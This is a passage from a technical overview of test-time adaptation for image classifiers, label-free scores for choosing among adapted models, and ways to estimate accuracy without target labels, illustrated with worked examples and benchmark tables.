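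The method requires control over the original training, so a hospital cannot apply it to a model that has already been trained in the usual way. It works only if the extra task and the main task depend on similar features. Predicting rotation may suit photographs of animals, but it would make little sense for microscope images of cells, which have no natural upright position.

### Changing the outputs only

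LAME, a method from 2022, leaves all the model's parameters alone and adjusts the predictions for a batch so that similar inputs get similar answers. If q_ik is the original probability of class k for input i, each round of the calculation sets the new probability z_ik to be proportional to

q_ik · exp(Σ_j w_ij z_jk),

where w_ij measures how similar the model's features are for inputs i and j. For example, suppose an input starts at (0.45, 0.55) and has two neighbours at (0.9, 0.1), each with a similarity of 1. After one round, the probability of the first class rises from 45% to 80%.

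Because LAME refines only the model's outputs, it needs no learning rate and can't corrupt the model for later batches. The developer still has to choose how to measure similarity and how many neighbours to count. LAME relies on features that already group the classes correctly, so if the shift has mixed the classes together, it spreads the errors. Maharana and colleagues note that output-only methods have limited capacity to adapt.

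### Teachers, students and neighbours

Small errors can accumulate when a model adapts for a long time. Maharana and colleagues report results on a standard CIFAR-10-C test in which 15 corruptions arrive one after another and the model is not reset between them. The unadapted model had an error of 43.5%. Recomputing the statistics reduced it to 20.4%. Tent's error was 20.7%, so its entropy updates gave no further improvement. When the sequence ran ten times in a row, Tent's error could rise above 50%, higher than the unadapted model's.

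CoTTA, also from 2022, slows the feedback by keeping two copies of the network. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and the teacher follows the student slowly:

teacher ← 0.999 × teacher + 0.001 × student.

At this rate, the teacher needs almost 700 updates to replace half of its original parameters. When the source model has low confidence in an image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies. The student and teacher start out identical and make the same prediction for an unaltered image, so the student first learns from the images with averaged predictions. After each update, CoTTA also restores a random fraction of the student's parameters to their source values. If that fraction were 1%, about 63% of the parameters would return to their source values at least once in 100 updates.

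RMT (2023) keeps the teacher and student but uses a symmetric loss that is less sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels. It also needs a small amount of source data. In the same test, RMT had an error of 13.9%, compared with 16.2% for CoTTA. Maharana and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to the test's large, shuffled batches of 200 images.

AdaContrast, from 2022, corrects pseudo-labels by comparing each image with its neighbours in a memory of recent target images. It also uses contrastive learning, which trains the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar features for different images. Its error in this test was 18.5%. Rusak and colleagues point out that AdaContrast's original comparison with Tent used Tent's default settings on a new dataset, so a properly tuned Tent would probably have done better than reported.

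### Why transformers are different

Transformers, now a standard architecture for images as well as text, mostly use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation over the features of a single input. Layer normalisation stores no batch statistics, so methods that only recompute these statistics cannot be used, and Tent loses the step that produced most of its gain on CIFAR-10-C.

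The July 2026 survey by Maharana and colleagues compares adaptation methods on SegFormer, a transformer that labels every pixel of a street scene. The model learned from clear-weather images and had to adapt to fog, night, rain and snow. The survey scores each method by the average percentage overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
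| Unadapted | 69.2 | 40.3 | 59.8 | 57.5 | 56.7 |
| Recomputed statistics | 68.5 | 38.2 | 58.5 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| Tent | 67.8 | 37.5 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| CoTTA | 71.5 | 42.8 | 62.5 | 60.2 | 59.3 |
| RMT | 72.2 | 43.5 | 63.8 | 61.5 | 60.3 |

Recomputed statistics and Tent made the model worse in all four conditions, while the teacher–student methods improved it. (A network without any batch normalisation would score the same with recomputed statistics as without. SegFormer's decoder does contain such a layer, which probably explains the small loss.)

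Tent can work on transformers because layer normalisation also has γ and β values that entropy minimisation can update. On ImageNet-C, it raised the vision transformer's average accuracy from 29.9% to 47.3%. Maharana and colleagues' conclusion that methods centred on batch normalisation fail on transformers whatever the benchmark is therefore too strong for Tent. However, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 1.4% on one type of noise, and by about half on snow and frost. Without the stabilising effect of recomputed statistics, Tent depends even more on the quality of the model's predictions.

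### Vision-language models

CLIP and similar vision-language models classify images by comparing them with text. An image encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The class with the most similar description gets the highest probability. A developer can therefore adapt the text side, the image side or the comparison between them.

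Test-time prompt tuning (2022) follows the same steps as MEMO, but it keeps only the altered copies of the image with the most confident predictions. It updates the embeddings of the prompt words around the class name instead of the image network, and resets them after each image. Both encoders stay unchanged, but each image still needs many copies and a backward pass through the text encoder.

StatA, from 2025, treats the image features of each class as a cluster and estimates each cluster's centre and spread from the unlabelled images, without changing either encoder. A penalty keeps these estimates close to what the text descriptions imply. The penalty matters most when a batch contains only a few of the possible classes, because without it the method might create clusters for absent classes. The developer has to choose the strength of the penalty.

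Other methods update CLIP's normalisation layers by minimising entropy, as Tent does. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ramen*, analysed what this does in a simple case with two classes, one normalisation layer and uncorrelated features. One small update increases the relative weight of feature h if

(t₁ₕ − t₀ₕ)² · E[p₀ p₁ vₕ²]

is above average. Here t₁ₕ and t₀ₕ are the feature's values in the two class descriptions, vₕ is its value in an image, and p₀ and p₁ are the predicted probabilities of the two classes. The update thus favours features that differ between the descriptions and vary strongly among the images. Such features often do separate the classes. But if a stream mixes sunny and foggy photographs, a feature that responds to fog also varies strongly, and the update may strengthen it by mistake.

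Their method, Ramen, therefore selects a separate set of past images for each new one:

1. Store the features and the entropy gradient of each past image, in a separate queue for each predicted class.
2. For a new image, retrieve the most similar images from every queue, so that they probably come from the same domain and the classes are balanced.
3. Combine their stored gradients, giving more weight to images that are similar and confidently classified.
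4. Update the normalisation layers, classify the new image and reset the model.

Ramen can use earlier images without accumulating changes to the model. Storing the gradients also avoids recomputing them for every retrieved image. The queue length, the number of images to retrieve, the similarity weighting and the learning rate still have to be chosen. The balance between classes also depends on CLIP's original predictions being reasonable.

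### Keeping several hypotheses

In the invented batch, entropy could fall to zero in two ways, with very different accuracies. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, found a similar effect in practice. They ran DeYO, an entropy method with an additional filter, five times on blurred ImageNet images, changing only the random seed. Final entropy was always between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy.

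They propose adapting several copies of the normalisation parameters at once and averaging their predictions. The copies share the rest of the network but use different optimiser settings. They minimise

(1/K) Σ_i H(θ_i) + λ Ω(θ_1, …, θ_K),

where K is the number of copies, H(θ_i) is the entropy loss for copy i, and Ω is a penalty for being too alike. This λ has nothing to do with the one in domain-adversarial training. In the version that worked best, the penalty encourages the copies to react differently to small changes in the image.

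Even without the penalty, averaging several copies gained 2.2 points over DeYO on a vision transformer that received images one at a time. With the full method, Shamsi and colleagues report gains of 3–4% on mixed corruptions and 1–2.5% when class frequencies change. Averaging makes the result depend less on one lucky or unlucky run, but it cannot correct an error that all the copies share. The method also needs more computation and has more settings to choose, including K, λ and the optimiser settings for each copy.

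### What each method needs

The last column of the table covers only what a method needs beyond the ordinary trained model.

| Method | What it updates | What the developer must set | Source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Whole network, before use | λ, learning rate, length of training | Labelled source data |
| Pseudo-label self-training | Often only γ and β | Threshold or q, how often to update the teacher, learning rate | None |
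| Recomputed batch statistics | μ and σ | Batch size, weight of the source statistics | None |
| Tent | μ, σ, γ and β | Learning rate, batch size, number of updates | None |
| EATA | γ and β, and batch statistics where present | Entropy threshold, strength of the drift penalty, learning rate | About 2,000 source-like images |
| SAR | γ and β | Entropy threshold, ρ, reset limit, learning rate | None |
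| MEMO | Model parameters, reset after each input | Alterations and their number, learning rate | None |
| LAME | Outputs only | Similarity measure, number of neighbours | None |
| CoTTA | Student and teacher networks | Teacher's speed, restoration rate, confidence threshold, learning rate | None |
| RMT | Student and teacher networks | Teacher's speed, weights of the losses, learning rate | A small sample |
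| AdaContrast | Network parameters | Memory size, number of neighbours, weights of the losses, learning rate | None |
| Test-time training | Shared early layers | Extra task, number of updates, learning rate | Labelled data, for the special source training |
| Test-time prompt tuning | Prompt, reset after each input | Number of copies, share to keep, learning rate | None |
| StatA | Class centres and spreads | Strength of the penalty | None |
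| Ramen | Normalisation layers, reset after each input | Queue length, number of images to retrieve, similarity weighting, learning rate | None |
| Several hypotheses | K sets of γ and β | K, λ, type of penalty, optimiser settings | None |

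## Scores that rank models without target labels

Trying several adaptation methods leaves a developer with many candidate models, because each method has several settings and each run produces many checkpoints. A label-free score is computed from each candidate's behaviour on unlabelled target data, and the developer keeps the candidate with the best score. Most of the scores below need no source data, so a hospital that has only trained models and its own images can use them. Each score assumes that good models behave in a certain way, so it can mistakenly favour the bad models that also behave that way.

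### Confidence

The simplest score is the mean entropy of a model's predictions on the N target inputs,

(1/N) Σ_i H(p_i),

where p_i is the model's list of class probabilities for input i and H is the entropy that Tent minimises. Lower is better, on the assumption that accurate models are confident. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, point out that the score fails when a model is confidently wrong, as a collapsed model often is.

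Take an invented set of ten X-rays, of which images 1 to 5 show pneumonia and images 6 to 10 do not. There are three candidates:

- A gives its predicted class a probability of 90% and is wrong only on image 10.
- B gives its predicted class 80% and is wrong on images 1 and 9.
- C has collapsed and gives every image a 99% chance of pneumonia.

| Candidate | True accuracy | Mean entropy (lower is better) | Nuclear norm (higher is better) | Agreement with the ensemble |
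|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.33 | 4.00 | 9 of 10 |
| B | 80% | 0.50 | 3.58 | 8 of 10 |
| C | 50% | 0.06 | 3.13 | 7 of 10 |

Entropy picks C, the collapsed model. The last two columns belong to scores explained below, and both put the candidates in the right order.

In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained more than 80,000 checkpoints for 11 medical imaging tasks and used 13 scores to choose among them. In four of the nine brain-scan and chest X-ray tasks, the checkpoint with the lowest entropy had a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, which is what a model gets by giving every patient the same answer. The best checkpoints in those four pools scored between 83.5% and 93.2%.

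### Confidence and variety

A better score also requires the predictions to vary. InfoMax uses the quantity that SHOT maximises in training, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy. Musgrave and colleagues proposed another, the nuclear norm. Put the predictions in a matrix P with one row per input and one column per class, and add up its singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of several independent directions:

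‖P‖_* = Σ_k σ_k(P).

If every prediction is fully confident and n_c inputs go to class c, the nuclear norm of the prediction matrix equals Σ_c √n_c. With 100 inputs and two classes, a model that confidently assigns every input to the same class scores √100 = 10, and one that confidently splits the inputs evenly scores 2√50 ≈ 14.1. A model that gives both classes 50% on every input scores about 7.1.

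The nuclear norm can be higher for a worse model when the classes are unbalanced. If 90 of the 100 patients are healthy, a perfect and fully confident model scores √90 + √10 = 12.6. An equally confident model that flags 50 patients scores 14.1, although at least 40 of its predictions are wrong.

### Clusters and stability

Other scores look at how the target inputs group together in the model's features. Soft neighbourhood density (SND), from 2021, measures how similar each pair of inputs is, turns each input's similarities to the others into probabilities w_ij that sum to 1, and computes their entropy:

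SND = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} w_ij log w_ij.

A high SND means that each input has many close neighbours. Suppose ten images form two tight, well-separated clusters of five. Each image then has four close neighbours, and SND is about ln 4 = 1.39. If a collapsed model puts all ten images in one tight cluster, each has nine close neighbours and SND rises to ln 9 = 2.20.

ClassAMI, which Musgrave and colleagues also introduced, groups the features with a standard clustering program and measures how well the clusters match the model's predicted classes. Transfer Score, published by Yang and colleagues in 2024, combines measures of how evenly the final classifier separates the classes, how strongly the target features cluster, and the mutual information between inputs and predictions. In one of Xiong and colleagues' brain-scan tasks, however, Transfer Score selected models averaging 47.3% accuracy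 from an algorithm whose best checkpoints reached 89.0%.

*Mixed Samples as Probes for Unsupervised Model Selection in Domain Adaptation*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues, proposes MixVal, which tests the stability of a model's predictions. MixVal blends pairs of target images, giving one image in each pair more weight. A blend counts as correct if the model gives it the class that it predicted for the heavier image. Pairs from the same predicted class test whether predictions are consistent within that class, while pairs from two classes test the boundary between them. A collapsed model gives every image and every blend the same class, so it passes every test. On a chest X-ray task where the best checkpoint reached 89.7%, MixVal's choice averaged 51.5%.

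Another weakness of all the scores so far is that they don't depend on which class has which name. If model A swapped its two answers on every image, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 10% and its scores would stay the same. Training on source labels makes a complete swap unlikely, but partial swaps happen. When Xiong and colleagues used InfoMax to choose among checkpoints of one pseudo-labelling algorithm on another chest X-ray task, the selected models averaged 39.5%, which is worse than guessing.

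### Agreement with the other candidates

EnsV, a 2024 method, compares the candidates with one another. Hu, Luo and colleagues, in *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, describe the procedure:

1. For each target input, average the predicted probabilities of all candidates and take the class with the highest average.
2. Count how often each candidate predicts that class.
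3. Keep the candidate that does so most often.

In the X-ray example, the ensemble predicts pneumonia for images 1 to 5, 9 and 10. Candidate A disagrees with it only on image 9, B on images 1 and 10, and C on images 6, 7 and 8. Ranking the candidates from fewest disagreements to most gives the correct order, A, B, C, even though the ensemble is right on only eight images, one fewer than A.

Ranking models by how often they agree with the majority vote relies on the models making different mistakes. If three models are each right 70% of the time on a two-class task and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they all fail on the same inputs, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and agreement with it does not measure accuracy.

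Shared errors can also reverse the ranking. If we add a second collapsed checkpoint, D, that gives every image a 98% chance of pneumonia, the average favours pneumonia on all ten images. C and D then agree with the ensemble on all ten images, A on six and B on five, so the rule selects a collapsed model.

Hu and colleagues prove that the ensemble has a lower log loss than the worst candidate, and they describe EnsV as certified to avoid choosing that candidate. But the proof covers only the ensemble's own predictions, and the candidate closest to the ensemble can still have the lowest accuracy in the pool, as the example with D shows. They acknowledge that EnsV may not work well when most candidates are poor, when there are only two, or when all are about equally good.

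EnsV never chose the worst candidate in its experiments. Each pool usually contained seven models made by the same adaptation method, each with a different value of one setting, so a random choice would pick the worst about 14% of the time. The table shows how often each score picked the worst model.

| Score | Standard tasks | Some source classes missing from the target | Source-free tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
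| Source validation | 16 of 110 | 2 of 24 | not applicable |
| Importance-weighted validation | 15 of 110 | 3 of 24 | not applicable |
| Deep Embedded Validation | 9 of 110 | 1 of 24 | not applicable |
| Reverse validation | 2 of 110 | 1 of 24 | not applicable |
| Entropy | 15 of 131 | 7 of 24 | 16 of 17 |
| InfoMax | 9 of 131 | 12 of 24 | 16 of 17 |
| SND | 33 of 131 | 3 of 24 | 11 of 17 |
| Corr-C | 80 of 131 | 4 of 24 | 3 of 17 |
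| EnsV | 0 of 131 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 17 |

On standard tasks, source validation was no better than chance at avoiding the worst model. SND was worse than chance, and so was Corr-C, which uses correlations between the predicted classes to measure confidence and variety. InfoMax did well on standard tasks but chose the worst model half the time when the target lacked some of the source classes, as expected of a score that assumes varied predictions.

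Reverse validation did nearly as well as EnsV on standard tasks. The developer adapts a model from source to target, uses it to label the target data, then adapts a second model from the target back to the source and checks its predictions against the true source labels. This doubles the training, and the second adaptation can cancel out errors made in the first.

The differences in accuracy were moderate. On the OfficeHome photographs and drawings, models chosen by source validation had an average accuracy of 66.3% over six adaptation methods, compared with 68.6% for entropy, 69.7% for reverse validation and 70.4% for EnsV. The best possible choices averaged 70.7% and the worst 60.3%.

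### When the score was also the training objective

Entropy and InfoMax selected the worst model in 16 of the 17 source-free tasks. Most of those tasks used SHOT, which trains on InfoMax itself, so every candidate had already been trained to score well on it. On OfficeHome, the models selected by InfoMax averaged 67.2%, the lowest available, while those selected by EnsV averaged 71.9%.

When a developer is choosing how much weight to give an entropy term in training, ranking the candidate models by entropy mostly ranks them by that weight, because a larger weight lowers the entropy whether or not the predictions improve. Computing the entropy on held-out target images does not help, because a model that has become confidently wrong will be just as confident on new images.

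The same problem can bias a choice between algorithms. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when a score is used to compare models from different algorithms, it may mainly pick those trained with an objective similar to the score. Musgrave and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Three of their ten algorithms train for confident, well-separated predictions, and the best score for all three was ClassAMI, which none of them optimises directly.

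### Pseudo-labels from a separate model

Another approach is to train an extra model just to stand in for the missing labels. *Pseudo-Label Validation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, proposes this for any adaptation method. Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, give a detailed version for a family of regression models that includes logistic regression:

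1. Split the labelled source data into two halves.
2. Train the candidates on the first half, each with a different regularisation penalty (a setting that makes the model smoother).
3. Train an imputation model on the second half, and use it to predict label probabilities for the target inputs.
4. Choose the candidate with the lowest loss on the target when these probabilities replace the true labels.

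The pseudo-labels contain errors, but the theory shows that some errors matter much more than others. Suppose there are N target inputs and m candidates. At input i, the imputation model's prediction differs from the truth by a systematic error B_i, its bias, plus a random error of typical size σ. For squared loss, the selected candidate's excess loss (its loss above that of a perfect model) is at most slightly more than the best candidate's, plus a term proportional to

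(1/N) (σ² log²(m/δ) + Σ_i B_i²),

where δ is the chance that the bound fails. The part from random errors shrinks as N grows, provided that the errors at different inputs are not strongly correlated. The part from bias is the average squared bias, which more target inputs do not reduce. *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift* (2023) had already proved a result of this kind for squared loss.

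For example, suppose the true chance of pneumonia is 60% for every target patient, and the two candidates predict 60% and 40%. One imputation model estimates 30% for half of the patients and 90% for the other half. Its average is 60%, so the developer picks the right candidate. Another estimates 45% for everyone. Its error on each patient is half as large, but a developer who uses it picks the candidate that predicts 40%.

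Weill and Wang therefore recommend smoothing the imputation model less than would be best for its own accuracy, by using the smallest candidate penalty. They also keep the predicted probabilities instead of rounding them to 0 or 1, since rounding would add bias.

The guarantee assumes covariate shift. In the earlier X-ray example with models f and g, the method makes the same mistake as importance weighting by picking f even under label shift. The conference paper reports that the method tracked target loss reliably in experiments with kernel methods and deep networks. None of the large comparisons discussed here includes the method.

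### Rankings that change from study to study

Musgrave and colleagues ran ten adaptation algorithms on 31 image tasks, with 100 random settings per algorithm and 20 checkpoints per run, which gave a million checkpoints. They tested 35 versions of the scores, measuring each version's rank correlation with accuracy and giving extra weight to checkpoints with a high score or high accuracy. On one OfficeHome task, entropy had an ordinary rank correlation of 0.85 with accuracy but a weighted one of only 0.25, because checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% had almost the same entropy.

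Source validation was the best score for six of the ten algorithms, ClassAMI for three and the nuclear norm for one. SND came last throughout, although the paper that introduced it a year earlier had presented it as a better way to tune.

Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, extended the comparison to text, tables and brain signals, mostly using simpler adaptation methods than deep networks. They repeatedly split both domains into training, validation and test parts, using each score to choose settings on one part and measuring the final accuracy on another. The correlation with target accuracy was 0.71 for circular validation (another name for reverse validation), 0.56 for importance weighting and 0.34 for MixVal. It was at most 0.06 for entropy, SND and Deep Embedded Validation. A model with a near-perfect score under importance weighting or circular validation could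 still have a true accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

The 2026 medical study found that no score was reliably the best. Source validation had a rank correlation of 0.68 with target accuracy on one brain-scan task and 0.07 on one chest X-ray task. Choosing between algorithms was harder than choosing between checkpoints of the same algorithm. On one task, source validation ranked a single algorithm's checkpoints with a correlation of 0.57, but the correlation was −0.04 when Xiong and colleagues pooled each algorithm's ten highest-scoring checkpoints.

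The models ClassAMI chose had the highest average accuracy over the nine brain and chest tasks, at 78.8%. Without one difficult chest X-ray task, a version of Deep Embedded Validation with rescaled weights (DEV-N) would have come first. A ranking of scores on past tasks is therefore weak evidence about which score to use on a new one.

### Tuning on target labels in published research

According to Musgrave and colleagues, most papers on unsupervised adaptation avoid this problem by using target labels to select checkpoints. Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, report that researchers have even tuned on the labels of the target test set, and that this has made progress look greater than it is. They tested label-free criteria for unsupervised, source-free and test-time adaptation and found that the accuracy a developer could realistically achieve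 was often lower than expected. Kaichao You and colleagues object that anyone who has some target labels could train on them instead, which often works better.

Some recent papers still use target labels for part of the tuning and say so. Lalou and colleagues choose settings without target labels, but for each adaptation method they report the score that gave the highest average target accuracy on their real datasets. Xiong and colleagues report the best score for each medical task, which they say they found with target labels, so the loss in practice "can only be larger". On the nine brain and chest tasks, choosing the score separately for each task gives an average of 81.9%, three points more than using ClassAMI for all nine.

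### How much of the gain survives

Musgrave and colleagues' figures show how each algorithm's advantage over the unadapted model changes when target labels are withheld. The unadapted model averaged 61.9% over 30 of the tasks. The table gives the gains in percentage points, averaged over the five training runs that each rule ranked highest.

| Algorithm | Score used | Gain with oracle | Gain with the score |
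|---|---|---|---|
| MCC (reduces confusion between classes) | ClassAMI | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| BNM (raises the nuclear norm) | ClassAMI | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| ATDOC (pseudo-labels) | Nuclear norm | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| DANN (domain-adversarial training) | Source validation | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| MMD (matches feature distributions) | Source validation | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| BSP (limits the largest singular values of the features) | Source validation | 1.2 | −2.1 |

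MCC kept about three quarters of its gain, and domain-adversarial training kept almost none. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used target accuracy to find the best score for each algorithm. Source validation often missed the improvement from adaptation. On DomainNet, it usually selected the checkpoint from before adaptation, so the result matched the unadapted model.

The loss was large on the remaining task, adapting from black-and-white digits to coloured ones. The unadapted model scored 57.6%. Domain-adversarial training reached 92.2% with oracle selection and 57.6% without it. The nuclear-norm algorithm reached 63.3% with oracle selection but averaged 24.8% with label-free selection.

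SKADA-Bench reports similar results for simpler methods. Some lost up to 10% in accuracy when the researchers ranked models by the best label-free score instead of using target labels. Seven of the 20 methods had a worse average rank than no adaptation. The best method, a linear mapping from source to target data, raised average accuracy on the eight real datasets from about 65% to 71%.

For a fair comparison on medical images, the unadapted model's checkpoint must also be chosen without labels. The table gives average balanced accuracy over the nine brain and chest tasks, calculated from Xiong and colleagues' results.

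| Models to choose from | Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | Source validation | 77.1% |
| Adapted, all algorithms | Entropy | 55.5% |
| Adapted, all algorithms | InfoMax | 76.8% |
| Adapted, all algorithms | Source validation | 77.0% |
| Adapted, all algorithms | DEV-N | 77.6% |
| Adapted, all algorithms | ClassAMI | 78.8% |
| Unadapted | Oracle | 84.0% |
| Adapted, all algorithms | Oracle | 88.5% |

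Adaptation improves performance by 4.5 points when the oracle selects the model using target labels. Without those labels, the improvement is 1.7 points with the best of the 13 scores, and a developer could not have known in advance which score would be best.

Luck again inflates the oracle figures somewhat. For each brain-scan task, the oracle picks the best of 1,350 checkpoints using about 100 target scans, and with that few scans, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about three percentage points. Luck explains less of the gap between the oracle and the scores on chest X-rays, where the samples are much larger. On the task with the widest gap, the oracle's checkpoint reached 89.7% and the one chosen by the best score reached 79.1%.

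### Choosing the algorithm and its settings together

The other 2026 paper from the same group combines the scores instead of relying on one. Its two-level method works like this:

1. Within each of nine algorithms, use each of 13 scores to pick a checkpoint, which gives 117 picks, some of them repeated.
2. Average the predicted probabilities of these picks for every target image, and take the most probable class as the reference answer.
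3. For every checkpoint in the whole pool, measure how often it matches the reference within each reference class, and average over the classes.
4. Deploy the checkpoint with the highest result.

Picking within each algorithm first ensures that every algorithm contributes equally to the reference. Averaging over classes prevents a collapsed model from doing well just by matching the common class.

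On seven brain and chest tasks, the selected models averaged 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best single score and 90.8% for the oracle. A simpler reference that averaged all the checkpoints, much as EnsV does, gave 83.0%, so about half of the improvement came from agreement alone. Using each score to pick from one mixed pool, rather than within each algorithm, gave 81.7%.

On this evidence, model selection can preserve more of the benefit of adaptation than the results for single scores suggest. For six of the seven tasks, the larger study reports figures for unadapted models chosen by source validation, which average 81.0%. The two-level method averages 85.0% on the same six tasks.

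The seven tasks leave out the chest X-ray task on which label-free selection failed worst. In the larger study, Xiong and colleagues built the same kind of ensemble for that task, and it was only 55.1% accurate, although the pool contained a model that was 82.9% accurate. A rule that selects the checkpoint whose predictions are closest to the ensemble's would probably have chosen a poor one.

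## Estimating accuracy without target labels

A ranking can identify the best candidate without showing whether it is good enough to use. If a hospital needs a pneumonia model that is right for at least 80% of patients, even the top-ranked candidate may fall short, so the hospital also needs to estimate the model's accuracy. Without labels, each method below relies on an assumption, and no estimator works for every kind of shift.

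### Average thresholded confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the target inputs, where confidence is the probability the model gives to its top class. This works if the model is calibrated on the target, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy, but networks are usually overconfident on shifted data. On natural variants of ImageNet, Garg and colleagues found that average confidence was off from the true accuracy by 18 percentage points, or by 6 points after they calibrated the model on source data.

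Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses confidence only to sort the inputs:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on source validation data. Say it is right on 800 of 1,000 examples.
2. Give each example a score s, such as the model's confidence or its negative entropy.
3. Choose the threshold t so that 800 of the 1,000 scores exceed it.
4. Count the target inputs whose scores exceed t. If 620 of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 62%.

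Some predictions above the threshold will be wrong and some below it will be right. With N target inputs, simple counting gives

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = (wrong above t − right below t) / N.

ATC sets t so that, on the source validation data, the number of correct predictions below the threshold equals the number of wrong predictions above it. ATC assumes that these two counts stay equal on the target. Suppose that, of 1,000 target inputs, 380 fall below the threshold and the model is right on 130 of them. If it is wrong on 130 of the 620 above the threshold, its true accuracy is 62%, as estimated. If it makes more confident errors and is wrong on 300 of those 620, its true accuracy is 45%.

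Garg and colleagues analyse a simple case with one reliable feature and one misleading feature. They prove that ATC converges to the true accuracy however much the misleading feature's link to the label changes, as long as the classifier gives the reliable feature some weight. When the two features conflict, the classifier becomes less confident, so more inputs fall below the threshold. A model that uses only the misleading feature stays as confident on the target as on the source. For a Colored MNIST model that relies on colour alone, ATC would therefore estimate about 85% accuracy when the true accuracy is 10%. The proof also requires the reliable feature to keep the same range of values, and ATC can overestimate accuracy if that range shrinks.

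*On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) shows that the choice of score affects ATC's estimate only through how the score orders the predictions. With two classes, confidence, entropy and several other common scores give the same order and therefore the same estimate. With three or more classes, these scores can order predictions differently. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) have equal confidence, but the second has lower entropy.

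The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of three accuracy estimates in tests by Garg and colleagues. All three use models calibrated on source data, and ATC uses negative entropy. The middle column is for the method that estimates accuracy as the rate at which two separately trained models agree.

| Shift | Average confidence | Agreement of two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural variants | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
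| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but its estimates were off by 11 and 18 points when the target classes contained subgroups that the source lacked (for example, a "dog" class might contain new breeds). A hospital that requires at least 80% accuracy could not rely on an estimate of 85% under such a shift.

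### What entropy minimisation does to the estimate

Adaptation methods such as Tent train a model to be confident on the target inputs, which can invalidate a confidence threshold chosen before adaptation. Suppose a two-class model has a threshold of 70%, and adaptation doubles the log-odds of every prediction. No predicted class changes, so accuracy stays at 62%. But an input with 61% confidence now has 71% and passes the threshold. If 250 of 1,000 inputs cross the threshold this way, the estimated accuracy, which is the share of inputs that pass, rises from 62% to 87%.

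The developer can choose a new threshold by running the adapted model on source data. This restores the estimate of 62% if adaptation has raised confidence equally on source and target data. But adaptation trains the model on target inputs, so it may raise confidence more on them.

*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared accuracy estimates before and after adaptation. On ImageNet-C, models adapted with Tent and with ETA (EATA without its penalty on drift) had the same true error, 56.6%. Estimates based on average confidence were off by 12.7 points after Tent and by 34.4 points after ETA, so the adapted models' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. ATC's average estimation error rose from 4.0 points before adaptation to 10.2 after ETA.

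### Agreement on the line

Another approach uses many models. Their source and target accuracies often lie close to a straight line, but fitting that line directly requires target labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), by Christina Baek and colleagues, reports that the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree on source and target data often follow the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the line can be estimated from unlabelled target data.

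The lines are straight after a probit transform, z(p) = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. For models h and h′,

z(Acc_t(h)) = a · z(Acc_s(h)) + b,

z(Agr_t(h, h′)) = a · z(Agr_s(h, h′)) + b,

where Acc is accuracy, Agr is the share of inputs on which the two models agree, and s and t stand for source and target. The slope a and the intercept b are the same in both equations.

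For example, suppose one pair of models agrees on 92% of source inputs and 73.4% of target inputs, and another pair agrees on 80% and 56.9%. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.5. A model with 90% accuracy on the source has z = 1.28, so the line gives 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.525, which corresponds to an estimated target accuracy of 70%. In practice, the developer fits the line to all the pairs of models.

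This version is called ALine-S. A refinement, ALine-D, subtracts the agreement equation from the average of the two models' accuracy equations, which removes b:

½[z(Acc_t(h)) + z(Acc_t(h′))] = z(Agr_t(h, h′)) + a · {½[z(Acc_s(h)) + z(Acc_s(h′))] − z(Agr_s(h, h′))}.

Each pair of models gives one equation in two unknown target accuracies. Three models give three equations in three unknowns. Larger collections give more equations than unknowns, so the developer looks for the accuracies that best fit the equations.

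Instead of using target labels, both versions assume that the shift changes agreement and accuracy in the same way. This is weaker than assuming that agreement equals accuracy, as the middle column of the table above does, but it can still fail. If the intercept for accuracy were −0.8 instead of −0.5, the model in the example would have a target accuracy of 59%, and nothing in the unlabelled data would reveal the difference. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work on a simple regression model in which the slopes for agreement and accuracy match but the intercepts may differ.

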